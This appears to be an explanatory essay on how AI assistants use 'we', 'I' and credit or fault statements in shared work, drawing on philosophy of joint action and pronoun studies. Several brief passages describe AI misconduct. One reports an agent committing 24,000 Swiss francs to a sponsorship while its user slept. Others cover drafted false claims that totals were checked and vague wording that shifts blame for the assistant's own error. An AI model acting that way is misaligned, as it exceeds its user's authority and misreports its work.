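# How AI assistants should talk about shared work, credit and responsibility with their users

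## Joint work between a person and an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that converses with a user and may also act for them, for example by editing files or running code. People use assistants to write reports, fix programs, plan trips and analyse data, and both the user and the assistant contribute to much of the resulting work. The assistant also talks about the work along the way: it writes "we can fix this" or "I ran the tests", tells the user that the plan was a good idea, and apologises when something breaks.

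Remarks about shared work are of three kinds. Pronouns show who is acting, with "we" presenting the user and the assistant as acting together and "I" and "you" separating them. Credit statements attribute the good parts of a result to someone, as in "your idea" or "I wrote this", and fault statements attribute the bad parts, as in "my mistake". A single sentence can contain all three: "We got there thanks to your idea, in spite of my mistake with the dates."

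People mostly know what they mean when they say things like "my mistake" to each other. A colleague who says it will usually redo the work, and may hear about it again at the next performance review. It is much less clear what the same words mean when a language model produces them, or how users understand them.

### From short answers to long tasks

A person and an AI assistant have more credit and responsibility to divide when the assistant works as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps with tools such as a file editor or a web browser, than when it answers a question in one paragraph. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how the size of requests changed among users of Codex, the agent that OpenAI sells for coding and office work. They had a classifier estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small random sample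 of individual accounts. The share of sampled users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This increase is among people who have taken up agents, and most people have not. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

Long tasks contain many small decisions, and the user makes few of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, using a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the model. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Each prompt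 led to around ten actions on average, and each turn produced about 2,400 words of output. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that users who hand over a task also hand over considerable authority over how to do it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had not simply stopped watching, because they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The typical stretch of unattended work was short, at around 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

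Agents do not always get long tasks right. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models). People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, while agents take on tasks that would occupy a skilled researcher for days, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The people in this role are responsible for a lot of work that they did not see being done.

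### A survey with a good idea and a wrong number

Suppose a company surveys 1,000 customers and finds that 61% are satisfied. An employee gives the results to an assistant and asks for an analysis. The assistant suggests comparing people who have been customers for more than a year with newer customers, which the employee had not thought of. That comparison becomes the main finding of the report.

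The survey did not ask people how long they had been customers, so the assistant has to fetch this from a second table, the company's list of contracts. It writes a join, an instruction that matches the rows of two tables by something they share, here the customer number. Unfortunately the list has one row per contract and not one per customer. Among the long-standing customers, 250 have renewed and therefore appear twice. All 250 are satisfied, as one might expect of people who chose to renew. The join produces two rows for each of them, and the assistant then counts rows as if they were people:

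| | Correct count | Count after the faulty join |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 610 of 1,000 (61%) | 860 of 1,250 (68.8%) |
| Customers for more than a year | 350 of 500 (70%) | 600 of 750 (80%) |
| Newer customers | 260 of 500 (52%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |

The two groups do differ, but by 18 percentage points, not the 28 stated in the report. The assistant made both the good suggestion and the bad join.

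The user planned to compare the number of people in the analysis with the number in the survey file. This check takes a minute and would have shown 1,250 people instead of 1,000. But the report is due and looks finished, so the user skips the check and sends the report to a manager. A week later, the manager asks why the analysis includes 250 extra people.

Joint work with an AI assistant is ordinary. Office workers who are not developers make up about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users, and data analysis is among their fastest-growing uses, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) traced who introduced each requirement for the work in 638 real conversations. In the data-analysis conversations, the models overtook the users in introducing requirements as the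 conversation went on.

There is also some evidence that users skip the check. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week and found that users checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points, when the assistant produced a document, code or something similar. The difference is small, and Anthropic notes that some users may have tested the output outside the conversation.

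By the time the manager writes, the user may not remember whose idea the comparison was. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with short ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers asked them where each idea had come from. People named the source correctly 92.4% of the time when they had done both steps alone, but only 37.7% of the time when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. The main finding of a report is surely easier to remember than one of the forty ideas each participant produced, but a user who tells the manager "I thought of comparing the two groups" could still sincerely believe it and be wrong.

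Here are some of the things the assistant could say in this case:

| | Before anyone finds the error | After the manager's question |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "We found a clear gap between older and newer customers." "I compared the two groups." "The data show a clear gap." | "We counted 250 people twice." "I counted 250 people twice." "The join produced duplicate rows." |
| Credit | "Your survey turned up something interesting." "The comparison was my suggestion." A line in the report: "Analysis written with an AI assistant." | "Good catch." "The comparison I suggested still holds." |
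| Fault | "I may have made errors, so please check the totals." | "My mistake." "I'm sorry, I should have counted customers, not contracts." "You sent the report without checking the total." "Neither of us checked the total." |

The assistant can also stay silent on any of these points. It has more than one audience, since it writes to the user in the conversation and the manager will read what it writes in the report.

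### What there is to divide, and among whom

The question "who did this?" can mean several things. Causal contribution is what a party did that changed the result, whether or not it deserves praise or blame, as when the assistant's join changed the figure from 61% to 68.8%. Credit is praise or recognition for a good result, as when the manager tells the user that the comparison was clever. Blame is moral criticism for a bad result, as when the manager calls the user careless. Accountability is the duty to explain a result, correct it and bear the consequences. The user is accountable here because the company expects them to send the right figures, whoever wrote the join. Psychological ownership is a person's feeling that the work is theirs, as when the user thinks of the document as "my report".

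People can distinguish between causing a harm and being to blame for it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story in which a user and an AI system together cause bank accounts to be hacked. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causing the harm and for blame. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI only carried it out, the AI scored 62.2 for causality but 47.4 for blame, so participants saw it as a large part of the cause without blaming it to the same degree. The user scored 82 and 86.7. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking as the means, the AI's scores rose to 79.5 and 73.7, well above the user's. Hacking bank accounts is very different from working on a spreadsheet together, so the exact scores may not carry over to everyday work.

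In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. People disowned work they had merely approved. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." They could also feel strong ownership of work beyond their skills, such as an illustrated children's book by someone who cannot draw. Only 42% were certain they could have done the task that felt like their own without AI, against 63% for the task that did not. The survey had 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy users recruited through the researchers' networks, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

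Accountability can likewise fall on someone who contributed little to the substance. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, considers a scientist who reviews a conference paper and submits objections that a model wrote. The reviewer is formally responsible for the review but may be unable to explain or defend it. Ye calls this an unowned judgment and argues that a record of who contributed what cannot fix it, because the record does not show whether anyone stands behind the result. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, make a similar point about office work, where a worker may have prompted, reviewed and accepted a text without being its author in any sense that would hold up under questioning. The user in the survey example did not do all three.

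At least five parties can have a share in the result: the user, the model that produced the join, the developer that trained the model, the deployer that offers the assistant to users, and third parties. The deployer may be a different company from the developer. In the example, it could be a software firm that built the assistant into a spreadsheet program and decided whether the program warns about duplicate rows. The third parties include the manager who relies on the figures, the customers who answered the survey, and whoever keeps the list of contracts.

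People's judgments about who caused an outcome can depend on which parties they have in mind. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to their story, participants judged the developer highly causal and lowered their ratings for the user, but not for the AI. A conversation that mentions only "you" and "I" leaves out the developer and the deployer. Some philosophers argue that certain harms done with AI leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

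### Three tests for a statement

Whether a statement about who did what is accurate depends on what each party causally contributed, which is sometimes easy to settle. "I ran the tests" is false if no test ran. "Your idea" is harder to judge, because one party can prompt an idea in the other. Kim and colleagues count it as indirect influence when the assistant asks a question or shows a draft and the user responds with a new requirement they would not otherwise have thought of. Calling that requirement "your idea" is accurate in that the user said it first, but it leaves out the assistant's part in prompting it.

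When an AI assistant describes shared work, its words can imply a status it may not be able to hold. An assistant that drafted a letter can write "I wrote this" simply to record where the sentences came from. If the reader takes it to mean "I am the author", it implies more, because an author normally also answers for the text. Academic journals refuse to list AI systems as authors largely for that reason. "My mistake" can mean that the error arose in the assistant's part of the work, or that the assistant deserves blame and can make amends. "We" may also imply a partnership.

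*What does the statement lead listeners to believe or do?* An accurate sentence can still mislead. Several people in the survey by Wei and colleagues were willing to disclose their use of AI if they could describe its extent, but feared that a bare label would make readers think they had done nothing. Journalists Ye interviewed in Chinese newsrooms hid their use of AI from colleagues who might think it lazy. "Analysis written with an AI assistant" would be true of the survey report, but the manager might conclude that the user had contributed nothing, or that someone had checked the numbers with special care. The request "please check the totals" could have led to the one check that mattered, but only the user would have seen it.

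## Whether a user and an assistant act together

A user and an assistant can both contribute to a piece of work without acting together. Philosophers who study shared agency, which means two or more parties acting on a joint aim, often start from an example by John Searle. Several people sitting in a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance in the park. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the people intend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, much of the later debate is about which intentions acting together requires and how those intentions must be related.

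This makes assistants a hard case, because people can observe their behaviour but not what lies behind it. For example, a tenant might spend half an hour drafting a letter to a landlord with an assistant, trading messages every minute or so. A programmer might ask a coding agent to move an application from one database to another and leave it to work for most of the afternoon.

### Bratman: intentions that fit together

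The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds acting together out of the intentions with which a single person plans ahead. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston, on his account, if five things hold:

1. Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the car trunk.
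3. Each intends that their sub-plans mesh, so that neither plan blocks the other, and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each one's intention will last if the other's does, and only if it does, other things being equal.
5. All this is largely out in the open, so that each can find it out.

An assistant does well on the third element. It makes the next draft milder when the tenant says the tone is too harsh, and it leaves a place in the text for photographs the tenant plans to attach. There is also some experimental evidence of responsiveness. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents different appetites for risk and paired them in a repeated task of joint decisions. The agents moved towards their partners' choices, as people had done in the same task. However, the agents were paired only with each other, not with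 humans.

People can respond to each other without acting together, as strangers do when they adjust to each other on a crowded pavement. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents picked up results that other agents had left in a common store, though nobody had told them the store was shared. The experiment does not establish that the agents intended to coordinate.

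Meshing becomes harder the longer the agent works alone. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was ever part of a shared plan or only a step the agent chose without consulting him.

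Whether an assistant can have the intention in the first element is much more contested. Yao holds that current AI systems do not form such intentions and create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, that does not mean the model has mental states.

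Bratman's own theory leaves more room for shared action between a user and an assistant than these verdicts suggest. He describes an intention largely by its role. It leads someone to work out how to reach the goal, rules out options that conflict with it, and tends to stay in place unless there is new information. A coding agent that writes a migration plan, rejects a library because the plan excludes it, and keeps to the plan for three hours has something that plays part of this role. Bratman also allows that the more complicated contents of an intention may be tacit and that different psychological mechanisms may play the same role. The agent would still have to aim for itself and the programmer to migrate the database, with the programmer's part included in that aim. An agent that stops at an important choice and waits for the programmer comes closer to this than one that guesses.

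The user may not meet the first element either. A tenant who only wants a letter may intend to use the assistant the way a passenger uses a self-driving car to get home.

The fourth element does not fit neatly. If the tenant stops writing, the assistant stops too, because it runs only when a message arrives. The coding agent may carry on long after the programmer has lost interest, until it finishes or somebody cancels it. The reverse can happen the next morning, when the programmer wants to pick up where they left off but an agent without saved notes has no record of the plan.

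As for the fifth condition, the user and the assistant can both read the conversation. Few users will read everything that a long coding task produces, but Bratman requires only that the elements be accessible. Yao denies that an AI system can take part in genuine common knowledge, in which each party knows that the other knows, and so on.

Failing one of these tests does not show that a user and an assistant aren't acting together. Bratman offers the five elements as sufficient and leaves open whether people can act together without them, though Yao presents a similar list, from an earlier paper of Bratman's, as necessary conditions. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) also limits the cases he is explaining. He includes two people singing a duet but excludes an orchestra with a conductor, because the conductor has authority over the players. A user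 who gives an assistant instructions looks more like the conductor than like one of the duet singers.

### Gilbert: commitments that bind both sides

Margaret Gilbert objects that Bratman leaves out what people who act together owe each other. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that Jack had an obligation to notice and slow down. In *Shared intention and personal intentions* she makes obligation a test for any account of shared intention. She thinks the obligation comes from a joint commitment, which begins only when everyone has openly expressed readiness to commit and ends only when everyone agrees to end it.

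A chat often begins the way a joint commitment does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* gives "Want to X?" and "Sure" as an example of such a commitment, and "Can you help me with this letter?" followed by "Of course" sounds much the same. But the user can close the window halfway through the letter without anyone's agreement, and hardly anybody would think this wrongs the assistant.

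Rebuke seems to work in one direction at most, from user to assistant. The programmer can complain that the agent skipped the tests it had agreed to run. In the survey example, the assistant could truthfully write "You sent the report without checking the total", but so could a stranger. A rebuke in Gilbert's sense comes from someone to whom the user owed the check, and the user owed it to the company rather than to the assistant.

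An assistant may also be unable to keep its commitments. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that are defective from the start because the agent cannot keep them, given how it is deployed. "I'll check the figures again on Friday" is an empty promise if nothing will start the assistant on Friday or if it will have no record of the figures. A deployer can add a scheduler and memory, so this obstacle comes more from the product than from language models in general.

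Bratman replies to Gilbert that obligations often come with a shared intention but are not essential to it. If a pillager and a plunderer raid a village and the plunderer is lazy about looking for loot, the pillager has no right to complain, because nobody can owe another person help with a crime. The two are still raiding the village together. Gilbert answers that these obligations differ from moral ones and hold even when one party has coerced the other into joining.

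Under this answer, even if an assistant is not a moral agent, it does not follow that it cannot be jointly committed. But the answer leaves open what else something needs in order to owe anything, and Gilbert treats joint commitment as a basic notion that she does not explain further.

Many philosophers also think it is too strong to say that no participant may leave without the others' agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker version, in which each participant may revise or drop the shared intention when circumstances change. Under that version, the fact that the tenant closed the window proves little, but an assistant would still need to be capable of owing and being owed something.

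### List and Pettit: a group with views of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group is itself an agent, one that forms attitudes and acts on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* sets out the simplest account of group attitudes, in which a group believes something if all or most of its members do. If this account were right, there would be little reason to say that the group has a mind of its own.

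Pettit's argument relies on cases in which a group reaches a different conclusion from its members. Three colleagues must decide whether to take the train from an airport, and agree that it has to be safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails on a different point, so all three would vote against it. But on each point, two of the three are satisfied. If the group votes on each point separately and accepts what follows, it will take the train, even though every member would have voted against it. Pettit thinks that such a group can have a mind of its own, because its decision is rational in light of its earlier judgments but not in light of any member's personal conclusion.

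Nothing like this happens with the letter. The pair's decisions are whatever the tenant accepts, and if the tenant's attitudes explain all of the pair's behaviour, there is no reason to think the pair has a mind of its own.

A long coding project is a better candidate. Suppose the programmer and the agent keep a file of decisions and treat each entry as binding. The programmer has ruled out paid services, and the agent has added that the application must support a million users. To satisfy both entries, they have to build a component that neither would have picked. The project's own earlier decisions then govern it, roughly as Pettit describes.

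Critics of Pettit say that individuals can produce this effect if each of them wants the group to be consistent, so there is no need for a group mind. His defenders can answer that the conclusion still isn't any member's own, and that the critics assume too much about how to explain a group's rationality. But the criticism is hard to answer for a pair like this one, because the programmer can delete the file.

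The company that employs the user is a much more plausible group agent than the user and assistant as a pair. Someone can also contribute to what such a group does without sharing its aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose rocket research helps the United States in the space race, though the student only wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage. An assistant could perhaps contribute to something the company does in a similar way, whether or not the assistant has any intentions.

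### Between partner and tool

Sven Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that machines can collaborate with people without being their equals. He writes about self-driving cars and military robots, and grades agency by what a system can do. A basic agent pursues a goal using representations of its surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some have a supervisor who can stop them or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and defend or change its conduct in response, which Nyholm says a car cannot do. A language model can at least produce the words of such a defence, but whether it understands them is disputed.

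For Nyholm, whether supervised work is collaborative depends on whose goal it serves. A child playing with toys while the parents watch is acting alone. But a child who rakes leaves because a parent asked, while the parent makes sure it goes well, is collaborating with the parent, even if the child does most of the raking. Both the letter and the database migration would count as collaboration by this standard.

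Supervision can exist without joint intention. A passenger can intend to use a self-driving car to get home, and the car can successfully pursue that destination, without either intending that they drive home together. Putting one party in charge does not create a joint intention, since a boss and an employee act together only when both intend the joint activity.

Nyholm could reply that by "collaboration" he means only a division of labour that depends on who sets the goal and who can intervene. That reply defends his account, but it makes collaboration a weaker notion than acting together in Bratman's or Gilbert's sense. Nyholm also restricts collaboration to systems that people can control, or at least stop or update.

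Other philosophers lower the requirements for the machine but not for the human. In *From tools to social agents*, Anna Strasser looks for the minimal conditions an artificial partner in joint action would have to meet. She also uses the term "asymmetric quasi-social joint actions" (Strasser 2024). Much of the motivation for this approach comes from infants, who take part in joint activities long before they have the rich network of beliefs that some theories of action demand. *A minimal architecture for joint action* (2010) focuses on representing, monitoring and predicting actions. A coding agent does a version of all three when it keeps the goal in a file, runs the tests and anticipates which changes the programmer will reject.

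One objection to saying that a user and an assistant act together is that partners need a common end, and something with no ends of its own can only help achieve other people's. Strasser and Wilby concede much of this in *The AI-Stance*. They describe machines as potentially expert in means but "completely silent" about ends, and argue that the result is still a joint action, though a lopsided one.

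This 2023 description fits current assistants less well. In the survey example, the assistant proposed the comparison that became the main finding, though the user was free to turn it down. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, the model also made some of the planning decisions. Proposing a goal is different from caring about it, but an assistant that proposes one still contributes to the choice.

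On the tool view, the user acts and the assistant is the instrument they use. Strasser and Wilby think this view rests on a false choice between full human agency and mere behaviour. Yao counts as pure tools only things like calculators and search queries, where the person keeps control of each step. Someone who leaves a coding agent to work alone for an afternoon does not have that control.

Defenders of the tool view have a good reply, that an instrument can be an agent. Farmers plough with oxen and police officers search with dogs. These animals perceive, choose what to do and sometimes surprise their handlers, but few people conclude that the ox shares the farmer's plan for the field. It is less clear how an instrument could suggest what the work should be about. A defender might say that the user adopted the assistant's suggestion as they might adopt an idea from a book.

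### How designers divide control

Researchers who design systems for people and AI to write, draw or compose with mostly leave these disputes aside and ask who controls what. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, reviewed 134 papers from leading conferences on human–computer interaction. They classified the 106 that described a concrete system or a detailed design:

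| Role of the AI | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: acts only when the user calls on it | 18 | 17% |
| Reactive: responds directly to what the user does | 34 | 32% |
| Semi-active: starts actions under specific conditions | 12 | 11% |
| Proactive: takes independent initiative | 9 | 8% |
| Co-operative: acts alongside the user | 33 | 31% |

Nearly a third of the systems count as co-operative, but the standard is low. One such system summarises peer reviews for an academic who has to write an overall assessment. The categories are also loosely defined. Elsewhere in the review, semi-active systems are those that help when users ask. The search covered papers up to August 2024, so it largely misses agents that work for hours. Zhang and colleagues set aside the question of whether machines have true intentions, so the 33 systems are not evidence that AI can meet Bratman's first condition.

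The review's three dimensions of control are more useful: who has the main authority, whether that changes during the work, and at what level of detail each party decides. In the survey example, the user had the final say throughout. The user chose the task and decided to send the report, while the assistant decided details such as how to join the tables. The assistant briefly influenced a higher-level decision when it suggested what to compare.

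### When "we did this" is true

Suppose the assistant says of the survey analysis, "We did this together." The accounts disagree about what would make the sentence true:

| Account | What has to hold | In the survey example |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Enough, though perhaps not necessary: both intend the joint analysis, their plans mesh, and the other elements hold | True if the assistant has states that work as such intentions and the user also saw the work as joint; otherwise open |
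| Gilbert | A joint commitment binds both | False unless the assistant can owe the user something and be owed something in return |
| List and Pettit | "We" refers to a group with attitudes of its own | Very doubtful for the pair, plausible for the company |
| Nyholm | The user sets the goal and supervises | True, even though the user skipped the check, because the user could still have stepped in |
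| Minimal joint action | The assistant represents the goal, and monitors and adjusts its work | Probably true, in a weaker sense than between colleagues |
| Tool view | Both are partners in the action | False: the user did the analysis with an assistant |

"We did it" can also be read in a less demanding way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig suggests that it requires one event with more than one agent. A user and an assistant meet this requirement if the assistant is an agent at all, and Nyholm's basic agency might be enough for that.

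Even if "we" is true of the whole analysis, it may not be true of each part. The user did not work on the join, so "We counted 250 people twice" is false if it means that each of them did the counting. If the analysis was a joint action, the assistant has some excuse for the wording, since football players can say "we lost the ball" when only one of them lost it. Some philosophers think people can do things together that none of them intends, so the double count could still be something the user and assistant did together, even though neither intended it. On the tool view, there is no team, so the assistant's sentence is wrong.

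Other sentences avoid the dispute. "Neither of us checked the total" describes two omissions without implying that anyone acted together. "You asked for the analysis, and I suggested the comparison and wrote the join" states only who contributed what, so someone who thinks of the assistant as a tool can accept it as readily as someone who thinks of it as a partner.

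## What "we", "I" and impersonal wording tell the user

During a long task, an assistant may choose between "we", "I" and impersonal wording dozens of times. Users mostly want to know who did what and who has to act next, and few will take the wording as a claim about shared agency in Bratman's or Gilbert's sense. "We" is the hardest of the three to interpret because it can refer to at least six groups.

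### Six uses of "we"

| Who "we" refers to | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The user and the assistant, working on a task | "We can compare older and newer customers." | Both have a part in the work |
| The user and the assistant, as parties to a conversation | "As we discussed, the report is for your manager." | The conversation contains that exchange |
| The assistant and a company | "We delete uploaded files after 30 days." | The company does this |
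| Human beings | "We humans tend to trust round numbers." | The assistant is human |
| The authors of a text that the assistant drafts | "We surveyed 1,000 customers." | The people who put their names to the text did this |
| Only the user | "We should send this to the manager by Friday." | The user should send it |

The first of these is the collaborative "we", which also appears as "let's". It is fairly safe in a plan such as "We can fix this", which the user can reject, but a report such as "We fixed this" can be false.

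The user can easily check "as we discussed" by scrolling up. The phrase is a mistake when the discussion never happened, or happened in an earlier session that the assistant has no record of.

When an assistant uses "we" for itself and a company, the user may not know which company it means. In a spreadsheet program, "we" could include the software firm that deploys the assistant or the developer that trained the model, and these can have different rules about the user's files. Using "I" instead doesn't solve this, because "I delete uploaded files after 30 days" would be an odd way to state a company's policy.

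"We" is risky in text the assistant drafts for the user. Suppose the assistant ends the survey report with "We checked all totals against the survey file" when nobody checked them. Once the user sends the report, the manager will take the sentence as the user's own word. "I" has the same problem in a draft because it refers to whoever signs.

The last use is the "we" that means "you", as when a nurse asks "How are we feeling today?" It softens an instruction and is usually harmless. But a user who reads "We should check the total" could reasonably expect the assistant to check it.

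### "We missed the duplicates"

After the manager's question in the survey example, the assistant could write "We missed the duplicates." This is true in the sense that neither the user nor the assistant noticed them. But "missed" suggests that the duplicates were already in the data, when the assistant's join had created them. The sentence also makes the assistant's mistake and the user's skipped check sound like equal oversights.

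The user might take "we missed the duplicates" as sharing the blame, or as a polite way of saying "you missed the duplicates". If the user pastes it into a reply to the manager, "we" becomes the user's team and no longer includes the assistant.

A longer but clearer version would be "I wrote a join that counted 250 people twice, and neither of us compared the total with the survey file." From this, the user learns to count customers instead of contracts next time and to check the total against the survey file.

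The vagueness of "we" can also favour the user. "We found a clear gap" gives the user some of the credit for a comparison that the assistant suggested. Sometimes "we" is the most accurate word. If an idea developed over forty messages, with each side changing what the other had written, "your idea" and "my idea" may both be wrong.

### When "we" implies being human

Of the six uses, only "we humans" is false regardless of what happened in the task. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates it from the collaborative "we". The evaluation, first published in May 2026 and since extended to 26 models, looks for behaviour that could lead users to treat a chatbot as a person or to depend on it. A model breaks one of its nine rules, the one on pronouns, if it writes "we humans", "our emotions" or anything else that places it among people. "Let's figure this out" and "as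 we discussed" do not break the rule, and neither does anything a model writes after the user has asked it to play a human.

The researchers started from real messages to ChatGPT. They kept 322 as the users wrote them and used a language model to rewrite others, for a total of 969 messages. Each of the 26 models answered every message once. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged all the answers, including its own, against the rules that each message could lead a model to break. This gave 3,147 checks per model, a little under a tenth of them about pronouns. Across all nine rules, violation rates ranged from 13.8% for xAI's Grok 4.7 to 67.3% for the same company's older Grok 3.

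The most striking result for pronouns came from messages about parenting, where the models' answers broke the pronoun rule in 92% of checks on average. This is perhaps unsurprising, since advice to parents often includes phrases like "we all lose our patience sometimes". Huang and colleagues describe the result as models speaking of themselves in the first person, but their rule is narrower, since "I" on its own does not break it. The best and worst models were 39 percentage points apart on pronouns and more than 50 points apart on every other rule.

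These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept a message only if an older model had already broken a rule in answering it. Fewer than 70 of the messages were about parenting. The researchers also filtered out programming, editing and similar requests, so the evaluation contains hardly any joint work.

The distinction seems easy to apply. When two people independently judged the same 20 answers for pronouns, they agreed on 19. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human judges in 87.5% of comparisons. But an assistant can pass this test and still mislead a user about who did what. For example, "We missed the duplicates" would pass because it does not imply that the assistant is human.

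### How often assistants write "I"

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked for 14 humanlike behaviours in four leading assistants of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each assistant. First-person pronouns and validation of the user were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four.

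The opening messages encouraged this. One asked what the assistant's favourite thing to do as a child was, which is hard to answer without "I". The researchers also chose scenarios about friendship, life coaching, careers and planning in which the user wanted to talk things over rather than get a document written. Counting pronouns also doesn't distinguish "I loved the beach", which refers to an invented childhood, from "I have sorted the list by price", which describes a step the user can check.

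Of the 14 behaviours, Ibrahim and colleagues call first-person pronouns "relatively innocuous" and are more concerned about others, such as claims to have feelings. They also ran an experiment in which 1,101 people talked with either a highly humanlike assistant or a minimally humanlike one. The results supported their assumption that these behaviours make people see an assistant as more human, but the two versions differed in many ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of "I".

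### What listeners make of "I" and "we"

Some of the most detailed evidence on how pronouns affect listeners is about human staff and predates current AI assistants. Packard, Moore and McFerran (2018), in *(I'm) Happy to Help (You)*, studied customer service staff, who are usually advised to say "we". Of 67 customer service managers shown two versions of a reply, 92% preferred "We are happy to help" to "I am happy to help". The researchers also wrote to 40 large online retailers. Every reply contained "we", and fewer than half contained "I".

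Customers turned out to prefer "I". In one experiment, 159 Americans imagined asking a shop about a late order and read one of three replies, which differed only in how the agent referred to the speaker. The researchers combined satisfaction and willingness to buy again into one score from 1 to 7:

| Wording | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | "I'm happy to help!" | 5.19 |
| No pronoun | "Happy to help!" | 4.38 |
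| "We" | "We're happy to help!" | 4.01 |

The difference between "we" and no pronoun was small enough to be due to chance. Participants who read "I" also thought the agent had more empathy and did more on their behalf. Packard and colleagues call the latter agency, and their analysis suggests that both impressions help explain the higher scores.

The researchers also had 1,277 email exchanges from an online retailer and records of what each customer bought in the following 90 days. When agents used 10% more "I", customers bought 0.8% more, while "we" made no detectable difference. The link remained after the researchers allowed for earlier purchases and for the topic and difficulty of the enquiry, but because the wording wasn't assigned at random, something else about the exchanges could still explain it.

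The agents were people, and their "we" meant the company, not the customer, so the research doesn't show that an assistant should say "I" instead of the collaborative "we". Packard and colleagues suggest that a "we" that includes the customer might help. The advantage of "I" also disappeared when participants imagined a salesperson who had a record of understanding them and going out of her way to help. Someone who has used the same assistant every day for a year may be in a similar position.

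The findings are more relevant to an assistant that speaks for a company. Packard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which customers held employees less personally responsible when the employees' appearance presented them as part of the firm. The study didn't test pronouns, but its result fits the suspicion that a company's "we" makes it harder to see who is responsible.

One of their experiments, with 451 participants, tested the word "you". Participants who read a reply that made the customer do the work, as in "you can look into the account", had an average score of 4.41, against 4.88 for those who read a version in which the customer only received help. They also thought the agent cared less and did less for them. "You sent the report without checking the total" also makes the user the one who acts, and most people would like it less than "we missed the duplicates", although it is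 more accurate. Training models on users' ratings could therefore push assistants towards the vaguer sentence. This is only a guess, since the participants were rating human agents who had made no mistakes.

There is less evidence about assistants. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated assistant that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text and speech. People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the assistant said "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding speech raised accuracy ratings more generally. A pronoun may therefore matter less than other things that make an assistant seem human.

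Cohn and colleagues varied whether an assistant said "I", and Packard and colleagues varied whether human staff said "I", "we" or "you". Neither study tested an assistant that says "we" to mean itself and the user, so neither shows whether "we can fix this" makes users trust the result more or check it less.

### Calling the assistant a teammate

Calling an assistant a teammate amounts to saying "we" about the whole working relationship, and some people who build AI products are wary of it. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about occasions when a team had used a language model or decided against it. The participants brought up the distinction between "tool" and "teammate" even though the interviewers took care not to introduce those words.

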